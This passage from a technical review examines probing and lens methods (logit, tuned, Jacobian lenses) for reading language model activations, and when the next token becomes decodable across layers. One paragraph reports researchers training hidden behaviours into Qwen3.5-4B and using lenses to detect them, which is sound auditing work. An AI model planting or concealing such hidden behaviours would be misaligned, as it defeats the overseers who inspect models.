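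Layer 18 was also the best of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. The probe's predicted probabilities were slightly more accurate than entropy's, but when each predictor was set to flag 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%. Mishra and colleagues recommend a fitted baseline and a paired comparison as the default for studies of this kind. This is sensible because comparing the probe with word counts alone would have made it look far more useful.

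### Giving the probe both

The difference between a probe's score and a baseline's score doesn't fully measure what the activations add. In the article example, the probe and the successor baseline have similar accuracy, but each is right on some positions where the other is wrong. A predictor that always picked the correct one when they disagreed would be right on 620 + 90 + 75 = 785 positions, or 78.5%. Some of those disagreements are luck, but a probe and a baseline with similar scores can still contain different information that would improve predictions if combined.

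The direct test, often called conditional probing, is to train one predictor on the baseline's inputs and another on those inputs plus the activation. The gain is the difference between their losses on held-out data. For a next-token probe, a convenient way to combine them is to add the baseline's log-probabilities to the probe's scores:

score of v = log(baseline's probability for v) + (W h + b) for v

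When W and b are zero, the softmax of these scores equals the baseline's probabilities, so training can lower the loss only by correcting them. After "is", for instance, the probe starts from probabilities of 0.25 for "the", 0.625 for "a" and 0.125 for "an", and must use the activation to adjust them. The baseline's probability for each training example should come from counts that leave out that example's document. Otherwise the baseline will predict better in training than in testing, and the probe will learn to rely on it too much.

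Pimentel and colleagues give the theory for this gain. If c is a function that reduces an activation R to simpler information, such as the current word, the gain about a label T is

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = I(T; R | c(R))

where I is mutual information. The right-hand side is the information that the activation gives about the label once the word is known. With perfect probes, subtracting separate scores and conditioning on the word give the same answer. The equality depends on being able to recover the word from the activation, and a linear probe may be unable to do that at deeper layers. Separate scores can then understate what the activation adds, so the combined predictor is the better test.

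Like estimates of V-information, estimates of this gain can be negative when training data is limited. Pimentel and colleagues estimated a gain of −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech with fastText as the baseline.

When Mishra and colleagues added activations to the nine measurements on their physics problems, AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, with a 95% interval for the gain from −0.001 to 0.137. But entropy alone scored 0.727, so the other eight measurements seem to have hurt more than they helped. The combination with activations scored 0.045 higher than entropy alone.

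## Decoding with the model's own output matrix

A full-vocabulary probe has to learn from scratch which direction in the activation goes with which token. The model's unembedding matrix already holds such directions, so researchers can apply the model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer. Decoders built this way are called lenses. The ones described here all compute

softmax(U × norm(M h + c))

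where h is the activation, norm is the model's final normalisation and U is its unembedding matrix. They differ in the matrix M and the vector c that they apply first.

### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the activation unchanged, so M is the identity matrix and c is zero. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that the readouts from successive layers of GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the model's final output.

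It can work because each layer adds an update to the residual stream:

final activation = h + (sum of the updates from all later layers)

The logit lens sets that sum to zero. It has no trained weights, so it can't learn to do part of the model's computation. A high score means the activation already lines up with the model's output directions. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the lens to looped transformers, which pass an activation through the same layers several times, and adds interventions to test whether the model uses the information the lens decodes.

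Belrose and colleagues report that the lens gave poor predictions for other models, namely GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the most recent input token. Including the model's last layer in the decoder only partly fixed the problem for GPT-Neo.

One cause is drift, in which the directions that carry a given piece of information change from layer to layer. Only the final layer's directions have to match the unembedding matrix. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the final activation (3, 4) gave logits of 1.98 for "are" and 1.13 for "is". Suppose an earlier layer stores the same information in the activation (4, −3), and the remaining layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (3, 4). The logit lens applied to (4, −3) gives 0.28 for "are" and 2.69 for "is", so it picks the wrong word even though the activation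 is not missing any information.

The other cause is bias. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many positions, did the same for the model's final output, and compared the two averages by their KL divergence:

sum of p(v) × log₂(p(v) / q(v)) over all tokens v

Here p is the model's average distribution and q is the lens's. The bias is zero if the two are equal. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if it gave every token a sixteenth of the average probability that the model does and put the rest on tokens the model almost never predicts. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

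These faults make the word "settled" ambiguous, because this report defines it by the logit lens. If the model's choice first ranks top under the lens in a late layer, the model may have reached that choice late, or it may have encoded it earlier in a form that the output step can't decode.

### Linear shortcuts between layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, corrected for drift by fitting M with linear regression:

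1. Run a set of sentences through the model and pick one random position in each.
2. Store the activation h at the chosen layer and the final activation at the same position.
3. Find the matrix A that minimises the sum of ‖A h − final activation‖² over the sentences.
4. On new text, compute A h and apply the model's output step.

They fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on another 3,000. This small training set is enough to determine A in a 48-layer GPT-2 with activations of width 1,600, because each row of A has 1,600 unknowns and 9,000 equations.

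In the early layers, the shortcut's top token matched the model's choice at 28% to 45% of positions. The shortcut beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to layer 44. Its top token was among the model's ten most probable tokens at 62% to 82% of positions in the early layers, but this test is lenient because a decoder that always guessed "the" would pass it wherever the model gave "the" a moderate probability.

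The logit lens is also a weak baseline for this method. A table of the token that most often follows each token, scored on the same positions, would show how much of the accuracy at early layers comes from the current token alone.

### The tuned lens

The regression treats all coordinates of the final activation alike, whether or not they affect the choice of token. Belrose and colleagues instead fitted the map to the model's output. Their tuned lens computes

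softmax(U × norm(A h + b))

with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer. A can undo the 90-degree turn in the example above. The vector b makes up for the average of the later updates, which the model may rely on as a constant and which the logit lens leaves out.

Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This has the same minimum as the loss for the full output distribution in the section on choosing a target. A starts as the identity and b as zero, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in all. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

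On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens and much less bias. Perplexity is the more informative measure, because a decoder that ignored the activation and always gave the model's average distribution would have no bias. A lens trained at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with a modest increase in loss. The increase was larger between layers whose activation covariances differed more (Spearman correlation −0.78), which fits the drift explanation.

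Those results date from 2023. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, have since trained 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They restricted A to the identity plus a low-rank matrix, which left fewer parameters to train. On GPT-2 Small, a lens trained at rank 64 had a final-layer KL divergence within 7% of the unrestricted lens's. Reducing the unrestricted lens to rank 64 after training raised its divergence by 54%. Very different matrices can therefore give nearly the same readout, so A isn't necessarily the translation that the model's layers perform.

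### What the model's output as a target prevents

In the cabinet example, training on the text's next token rewards a probe for predicting "are" even when the model is about to output "is". A tuned lens has a higher loss if it predicts "are", because its training target gives "is" the higher probability. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned.

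*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes lenses trained to match the true next-token probabilities instead of the language model's output. The researchers could calculate these probabilities because the text came from hidden Markov models, a type of random process. They warn that such a lens may bring out mechanisms that the language model doesn't use. That risk was acceptable because they wanted to know whether the activations contained useful structure. For completeness, they also trained lenses on the language model's own output.

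If the lens is trained to match the model's output, it is no longer rewarded for predicting tokens that the model won't output. But it is still rewarded for predicting the output token before the model has computed it, for instance by mapping "plural subject" directly to "are".

### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, finds the directions in the activation that matter most to the lens:

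1. For a candidate direction, erase the activation's component along it by replacing that component with its average over the dataset.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure. The average over many activations is the direction's influence on the lens.
3. Search for the direction with the most influence, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on.
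4. Erase each direction from the model's own activations at that layer, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens correlated strongly with its influence on the model (Spearman correlation of 0.89). No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is evidence that the lens does not rely on features the model doesn't use.

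A second test checked whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. For each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another input. The changes in the two outputs were more alike at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

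Neither test shows that the model has already chosen its token at that layer. A direction that encodes "plural subject" would pass both. Erasing it would make "are" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's, even if the model doesn't turn "plural" into "are" until ten layers later.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a lens that isn't trained to predict anything. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes, the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation shifts the final activation. For layer ℓ, its matrix is

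J = average of ∂(final activation at position s) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ, position t)

over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions s from t onwards. The readout is softmax(U × norm(J h)).

In the two-coordinate example, raising the first coordinate by 0.1 shifts the final activation by (0, 0.1), and raising the second by 0.1 shifts it by (−0.1, 0). Dividing these shifts by 0.1 gives the columns of J, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so J is the 90-degree turn. J matches the map that a regression would find because the remaining layers in this example are linear. Real layers are nonlinear, so J varies with the prompt, which is why it is averaged over prompts.

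To fit the lens:

1. Run a prompt through the model and store the activations.
2. For each coordinate of the final activation, run a backward pass to get its derivatives with respect to the activations at every layer.
3. Average the derivatives over positions, then over prompts.

The standard version uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For a model with activations of width 2,048, each sequence takes 2,048 backward passes, which software can batch. Fewer sequences may be enough. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for images and text, the similarities between layers' lens directions looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000.

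Anyone reproducing the lens should check which average the code computes. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the reference code sums over the later positions instead of averaging. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which have unusual statistics.

Because of the averaging, the readout shows words that the model is disposed to produce at some point, which needn't include the next token. For example, with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" in the activation makes "8" more likely. In most other contexts, it would make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later, and the average keeps this general effect.

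For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the readout about 70% of the way through the network, and 42 followed a little later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout rarely matched the model's next token in the early layers. Agreement rose slowly through the middle layers and steeply in the last few.

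*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) helps to explain the late turn. It finds that in later layers most of the measured effect falls on the same position or the ones just after it, even though the lens averages over all later positions. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the lens also favours feature directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across positions and contexts. A feature that matters in only one kind of context may therefore not show up.

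### The dispute over early answers

Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "color" first, then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" lower in its list at some layers.

They then compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's next token. They counted a concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for a range of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the token after the tested position was uninformative, so decoding that token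 could reveal little about the concept.

The lenses also differed in how much their directions affect the model. In two-step questions, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as erasing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant" in the question about legs, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked substantially less often.

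The ranking is different for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. This may be partly because the Jacobian lens has no constant term to approximate the average update from later layers.

When a tuned lens predicts "red" at an early layer, the prediction could reflect the model's state or a correlation that the lens has learned. There are three reasons to think it reflects the model's state. A lens that beats its baselines on held-out text must be using something in the activation. The causal tests suggest that the model uses the same directions. And the lens is trained to match the model's own output, so training doesn't reward it for finding answers that the model won't give. By this report's definition, the token is decodable at that layer.

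The best evidence that the lens itself makes the final step comes from the depths at which swaps take effect. Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") with swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). The concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the model had already held the answer at those earlier layers, swapping it there should have worked too. However, both swaps used the Jacobian lens's directions, so an early layer might still hold the answer along another direction that the swap left untouched.

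A trained linear classifier also seems to give answers too early. To handle words longer than one token, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens". For about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, and averaged the model's activations at the stopping point. They then used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, to get a direction for each word. The result is in effect a next-word probe, and it sometimes gave the answer too early, so an early success by an ordinary next-token probe is open to the same doubt.

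In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens may have made little use of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix was close to the identity there and that removing the bias b made its readout nearly the same as the logit lens's. They conclude that the lens was ignoring its input, but the result shows only that its improvement over the logit lens didn't come from the input. The near-identity matrix might also partly reflect training, since a tuned lens that starts at the identity and trains briefly may stay close to it. A low loss in early layers is not evidence of an early prediction unless it is lower than the loss of a constant guess.

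The evidence favours treating a tuned lens's early answer as a forecast of the model's final output, at least for questions that need an intermediate step. This evidence is limited because the Jacobian lens's inventors ran the comparison, and they used Anthropic's own models. A more direct test would check whether a swap along the tuned lens's direction for the answer, at the first layer where the answer appears, changes the output.

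Independent results for the Jacobian lens are mixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B and used the lens to look for words linked to them. When they decoded differences in weights, the Jacobian lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. A refinement called the J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings, but fitting it requires labelled examples of intermediate concepts.

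The readouts also miss some content. Each direction corresponds to one token, so "photosynthesis" shows up only as a fragment such as "phot". In roughly the first third of the network the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may miss content there. Pettyjohn and colleagues regard trained lenses and the Jacobian lens as complementary. In their case studies, the parts of the model where a behaviour was most visible weren't always the best places to intervene.

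### Comparing the decoders

The table compares the lenses with an ordinary linear probe, for a model with activations of width d.

| Decoder | Fitting | Numbers to fit per layer | Target | Baselines to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | None | Majority label, repeating the current token |
| Linear shortcut | Least squares on thousands of positions | d² | Final activation | Logit lens, commonest successor |
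| Tuned lens | Gradient descent on millions of tokens | d² + d | Model's output distribution | Average output distribution, lens with only b trained, commonest successor |
| Jacobian lens | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 prompts | d² | None (it averages derivatives) | Similar prompts that don't need the concept |
| Linear probe with V classes | Gradient descent on labelled activations | V × (d + 1) | Any label | Majority label, commonest successor, word counts, control task |

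If the score is agreement with the model's choice, each of these decoders should also be compared with the majority baseline. Comparing the full tuned lens with one that trains only b and keeps A fixed at the identity shows how much training A adds.

The Jacobian lens needs a different kind of baseline when researchers use it to look for concepts. If they count a concept as found when it appears at any layer, it has many chances to appear by luck. The readouts also contain many related words. After a model had read only "shark" in a list of words, its readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". To show that a model works out "spider" as a step towards answering "8", a researcher should therefore check how often "spider" appears for similar prompts about other animals.

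## Where the next token becomes readable across layers

Researchers can measure how early a model's next token becomes readable in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same model. Four measures are useful:

- *First match* is the first layer at which a decoder ranks the model's choice top.
- *Last change* is the layer from which the decoder ranks the model's choice top all the way to the end. Under the logit lens, this is where the model has settled.
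- *Flip rate* is the share of prompts on which a layer's top guess differs from the model's choice.
- *First reliable margin* is the first layer at which the decoder beats a named baseline on held-out prompts by more than chance could explain.

Suppose an eight-layer model outputs "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". For each layer, the table shows a decoder's top guess on this prompt and how often its top guess matches the model's choice on 1,000 held-out prompts. Always guessing the token that most often follows the current one is right on 33% of the same prompts.

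| Layer | Guess on this prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate | Margin over successor baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "of" | 24% | 76% | −9 |
| 2 | "are" | 27% | 73% | −6 |
| 3 | "is" | 31% | 69% | −2 |
| 4 | "is" | 34% | 66% | 1 |
| 5 | "are" | 41% | 59% | 8 |
| 6 | "is" | 52% | 48% | 19 |
| 7 | "are" | 70% | 30% | 37 |
| 8 | "are" | 100% | 0% | 67 |

The first match is at layer 2 and the last change is at layer 7. If the margins are accurate to within about 3 points, the first reliable margin is at layer 5. The "are" at layer 2 may well be luck, because each extra layer is another chance for the decoded token to match the final token by accident. Averaging the first match over many prompts doesn't remove this bias.

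The flip rate is one minus the accuracy, so it needs the same baselines. If the model chooses "the" on 10% of prompts, a decoder that always guesses "the" has a flip rate of 90% at every layer.

The gap between first match and last change can vary with the prompt. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 as it answered questions from three or five documents, only one of which held the answer. On average, the gap between the layer where the correct answer first ranked top and the layer from which it stayed there was widest when that document was in the middle. GPT-2 also answered least accurately in that case. The result covers only one 12-layer model, but it shows that first match alone can miss a difference between prompts.

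### Early guesses are mostly common tokens

Gupta and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which supplied some of the token frequencies given earlier, was mainly about how predictions change across layers. They used the tuned lens to read the top guess at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and sorted the guesses by how common each token is in Wikipedia.

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final choices. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10% of early guesses, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer. The other three models showed the same trend.

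When Pythia's first-layer guess was one of the ten most common tokens, it differed from the model's final choice almost 80% of the time. For guesses outside the hundred most common tokens, the rate was close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine" and argue that early layers have gathered too little context to do better than corpus statistics.

These figures imply that on roughly 15% of all prompts, the first layer predicted a top-ten token that matched the final prediction. How good that score is depends on the majority baseline, which is the share of prompts on which Pythia's final prediction is its most common one. That share must be at least 3.3%, because ten tokens account for 33% of the final predictions, and it could be several times higher. A table of each token's most common successor would probably score higher than the majority baseline.

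The early guesses may also come from the lens rather than the model, since a tuned lens that extracts little information from an activation can fall back on the model's average output. With the logit lens, the top guesses in early layers were mostly tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, and they ran two checks on the tuned lens.

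In the first check, the tuned lens gave each token about the same average probability as the model's final layer did. This rules out an exaggerated preference for common tokens, but the lens could still be falling back on those average probabilities.

For the second check, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on how often the lens trains on that one token. But the lens's constant vector might push every activation towards common tokens, which would raise "the" along with the others. Training the constant alone would test this.

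### Parts of speech

Gupta and colleagues also grouped the models' final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 prompts for each category. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first ranked top around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

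The authors call this "complexity-driven depth use", in which easier tokens need fewer layers. But the result could come largely from early layers guessing common tokens. Suppose an early layer guesses "the" on 600 of 1,000 prompts regardless of context, and the model finally chooses "the" on 100 of the 1,000. About 60 of those 100 prompts will match by luck, so "the" will seem readable on 60% of the prompts where it is the answer, even though about 540 of the 600 guesses are wrong. A noun that the layer never guesses will score zero.

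The match rates by part of speech measure recall, since they are computed by taking the final token and checking earlier guesses against it. The flip rates for common guesses concern precision. Early layers can have high recall for function words and still have flip rates near 80%, as in Pythia. Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis using the layer where the guess last changed, instead of the layer where it first matched the final token, and found a similar order. This measure is less affected by isolated lucky matches, but repeated default guesses of "the" would still count as stable whenever "the" was the final token.

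A fairer comparison would report recall by part of speech for both the lens and the successor baseline. If the lens's lead over the baseline in early layers were still larger for function words than for nouns, the evidence for an early prediction would be much stronger.

### Facts that take several tokens

For factual recall, Gupta and colleagues used questions from the MQuAKE dataset whose answers had one, two or three tokens. For instance, the answer to "The Statue of Liberty is located in" is "New York City". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

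In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12. The later tokens are easier because the earlier ones are already in the prompt. After "New York", a table of common next tokens might well predict "City" without any model, so layer 12 isn't necessarily where factual recall happens.

One-token answers appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, whereas the first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that longer answers appear later because the model has to predict the rest of the answer too. Word frequency might also explain part of the difference, because tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones.

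The results for each token position also come from different sets of prompts. For three-token answers, Pythia had 409 usable prompts for the first token and 924 for the third. When the researchers looked at wrong answers instead, using Gemini 2.5 to identify where each answer ended, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. The third token still appeared at an earlier layer than the first in all four models.

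### Multiple choice in two phases

The lens shows a different pattern when the prompt limits the possible answers. Gupta and colleagues used four tasks, including MMLU, which has exam questions with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels a sentence "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples.

In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking, and in the second half their order changed. Pythia's middle layers tended to favour A on MMLU, and on SST they ranked "positive" ahead of "negative", on average, until the last layer. A decoder that always outputs "positive" would therefore agree with the middle layers most of the time, so the baseline for any claim that the answer is readable early is the share of prompts on which Pythia answers "positive".

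The researchers then tested the two phases with activation patching. They copied the activation at the position where Pythia produces its SST answer into the same layer and position of an MMLU run. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer after a transition in the middle of the network.

This result doesn't depend on the lens. It shows that by the middle layers, the activation at the last position largely determines which set of answers the model will use. If the patch is made earlier, later layers can still recover the MMLU format from the rest of the prompt. The test doesn't show when the model chooses between A and B, since both the option set and the answer come from the patched activation. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers would test that.

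The lens predicted the transition layer well for three of the models. It failed for Llama3-8B, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, ranked near the top on SST. The measure required the top tokens to be exactly the valid options, so one plausible extra word could delay the predicted transition.

### The four-stage account

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) divide the network into four stages instead of two. They studied GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly on a million tokens from The Pile.

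| Stage | What the layers do, on this account | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Probes for word sense do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | The logit lens's output moves towards the model's |
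| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities | Neurons that lower token scores become common |

Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models without retraining them. Interfering with the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy.

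The entropy of the logit lens's output and its KL divergence from the model's final output indicate where predictions form. Both began to fall steadily at about the middle of the network. "Prediction neurons" began to appear at around the same depth. These are feed-forward units whose output strongly raises the scores of particular tokens, and they were most common at about 85% of the depth. "Suppression neurons", which lower token scores, then outnumbered them in the last layers.

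Lad and colleagues also trained linear probes on 32 of these prediction neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token in the text would end in "-ing", using balanced classes. Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own top-1 prediction. That fits their idea that many neurons contribute to the prediction of the next token. But the probes had an advantage because they were trained only on this two-way question, with labels taken from the text, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary.

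The midpoint seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that determiners reach the top rank by layer 5 of 32. The difference in decoders could explain much of the conflict, because drift can hide an early token from the logit lens, while the tuned lens can be correct just by guessing common tokens. Lad and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of token, which they acknowledge as a limit and which could hide a group that becomes readable early.

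The stages don't have sharp boundaries. The match between prediction neurons and the lens's progress is a correlation. These neurons were five to eight times as dense in later Phi models as in GPT-2, so their density can vary a lot between models of similar size.

### A layer where the answer becomes fixed

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (July 2026) make the much stronger claim that a model commits to a multiple-choice answer at one particular layer, and that this layer varies little across datasets. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models on four sets of 100 four-option questions. At every layer, they ranked the four option letters against one another, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. They define the "hard decision layer" as the one at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most.

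| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The accuracies are for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, and the "before" and "after" columns are averages over layers. The layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from 18 to 23 for Llama and from 32 to 33 for Granite. After Llama was fine-tuned on SuperGPQA, its layer was 18 again.

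By this definition, every model has a hard decision layer, because some layer must show the largest improvement. Whether the answer becomes fixed there is a separate question, which the average ranks help answer. For Qwen, the eventual answer's average rank at layer 25 was between 1.01 and 1.09 on the four datasets, so it ranked first on at least 91 of the 100 questions in each. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97. Even if every answer that wasn't first ranked last, at most 67 of the 100 could have ranked first, so at least 33 changed after Llama's hard decision layer.

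Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compare the accuracy before the hard decision layer with 25%, the chance rate for four options. But a layer that always predicts the same letter is right whenever that letter is the correct answer, which can easily be 30% of the time in a sample of 100 questions. Such a bias could explain most of the early accuracies but not Mistral's 45%, so the correct letter was readable well before layer 20 on many questions.

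The sharp jump may also partly reflect drift, which the logit lens doesn't correct. A linear probe trained on each layer's activations could show whether the letter was readable earlier. With roman numerals as labels, accuracy rose gradually from the same layer instead of jumping, and Qwen gained another 20 points between the later layers' average and the final output.

Lad and colleagues found that models usually still work after any one middle layer is removed, which is hard to reconcile with a single decisive layer. Both results could be right, since the two studies used different models and tasks. The decision could also appear at one layer after earlier layers have prepared it. Deleting the hard decision layer and rerunning the same questions would test whether it matters more than other layers.

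The paper also reports that larger models reach their next-token prediction at a shallower relative depth. The four models it compares come from four different companies and differ in training as well as size.

### Do harder problems take more layers?

If easy tokens become readable earlier, hard problems might use more of the network. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with short family stories. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the next token should be "daughter". Longer stories require the model to combine up to ten relations, with 100 stories of each length. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out in one forward pass.

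In every model tested, the logit lens gave words for family members a high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters. This result shows where the type of answer becomes readable, but not where the correct relation does.

In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length and stayed low throughout. In the largest models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

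Phi-4-Reasoning also shows why the choice of target token matters. On ten-step stories, the correct relation ranked first up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a string of underscores. A depth measure that used the top last-layer token as its target would have tracked the underscores. The authors suspect that the prompt format was wrong for the model.

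A second experiment used patching to find the layers at which information about a relation moves between positions. The researchers changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", and then restored the original activation at one layer and position to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word's position at an earlier layer. It also reached the last position earlier on average, but not in stories with a wider mix of relations. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting.

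The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the correct answer became readable at later layers for harder stories, especially in larger models. When they updated only small additions to the attention layers, it became readable at similar depths for stories of all lengths, although patching suggested that longer stories still used more layers to move information around. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training, so we may learn little about ordinary models from them.

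The findings for pretrained models partly contradict earlier work by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, who found no sign that harder problems use more depth. Curth and colleagues point out that those studies averaged over many answer tokens and controlled difficulty less tightly. That is a reasonable explanation, but the lens evidence from Curth and colleagues comes from a few larger models on one artificial task. The mix of correct relations may also vary with story length, so each length needs its own majority baseline. Without it, a difference in the layer where accuracy starts to rise can't be treated as a difference in reasoning.

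### The current word is readable first

Across layers, the readability of the current word's identity follows nearly the opposite course to that of the next token. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models and six languages to predict the lemma (dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and inflection (such as past tense or plural) of the word at each position.

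Linear probes recovered the lemma with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, and accuracy then declined with depth. It fell steeply in some models, from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, but much less in Pythia-6.9B. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer in most languages.

Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, but their results are mixed. They report both that small neural networks recovered lemmas better than linear probes in every language and that linear probes did better in every language. Their finding that linear readability declines in deeper layers is safer to rely on.

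They also ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label. Selectivity was near zero for lemmas and 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. Near-zero selectivity is normally a warning, but it is expected for lemmas because a lemma is close to a fixed label for each word, so a probe that can recognise words will do well on both tasks. The result shows that the probe memorises a label for each word, which is compatible with word identity being readable.

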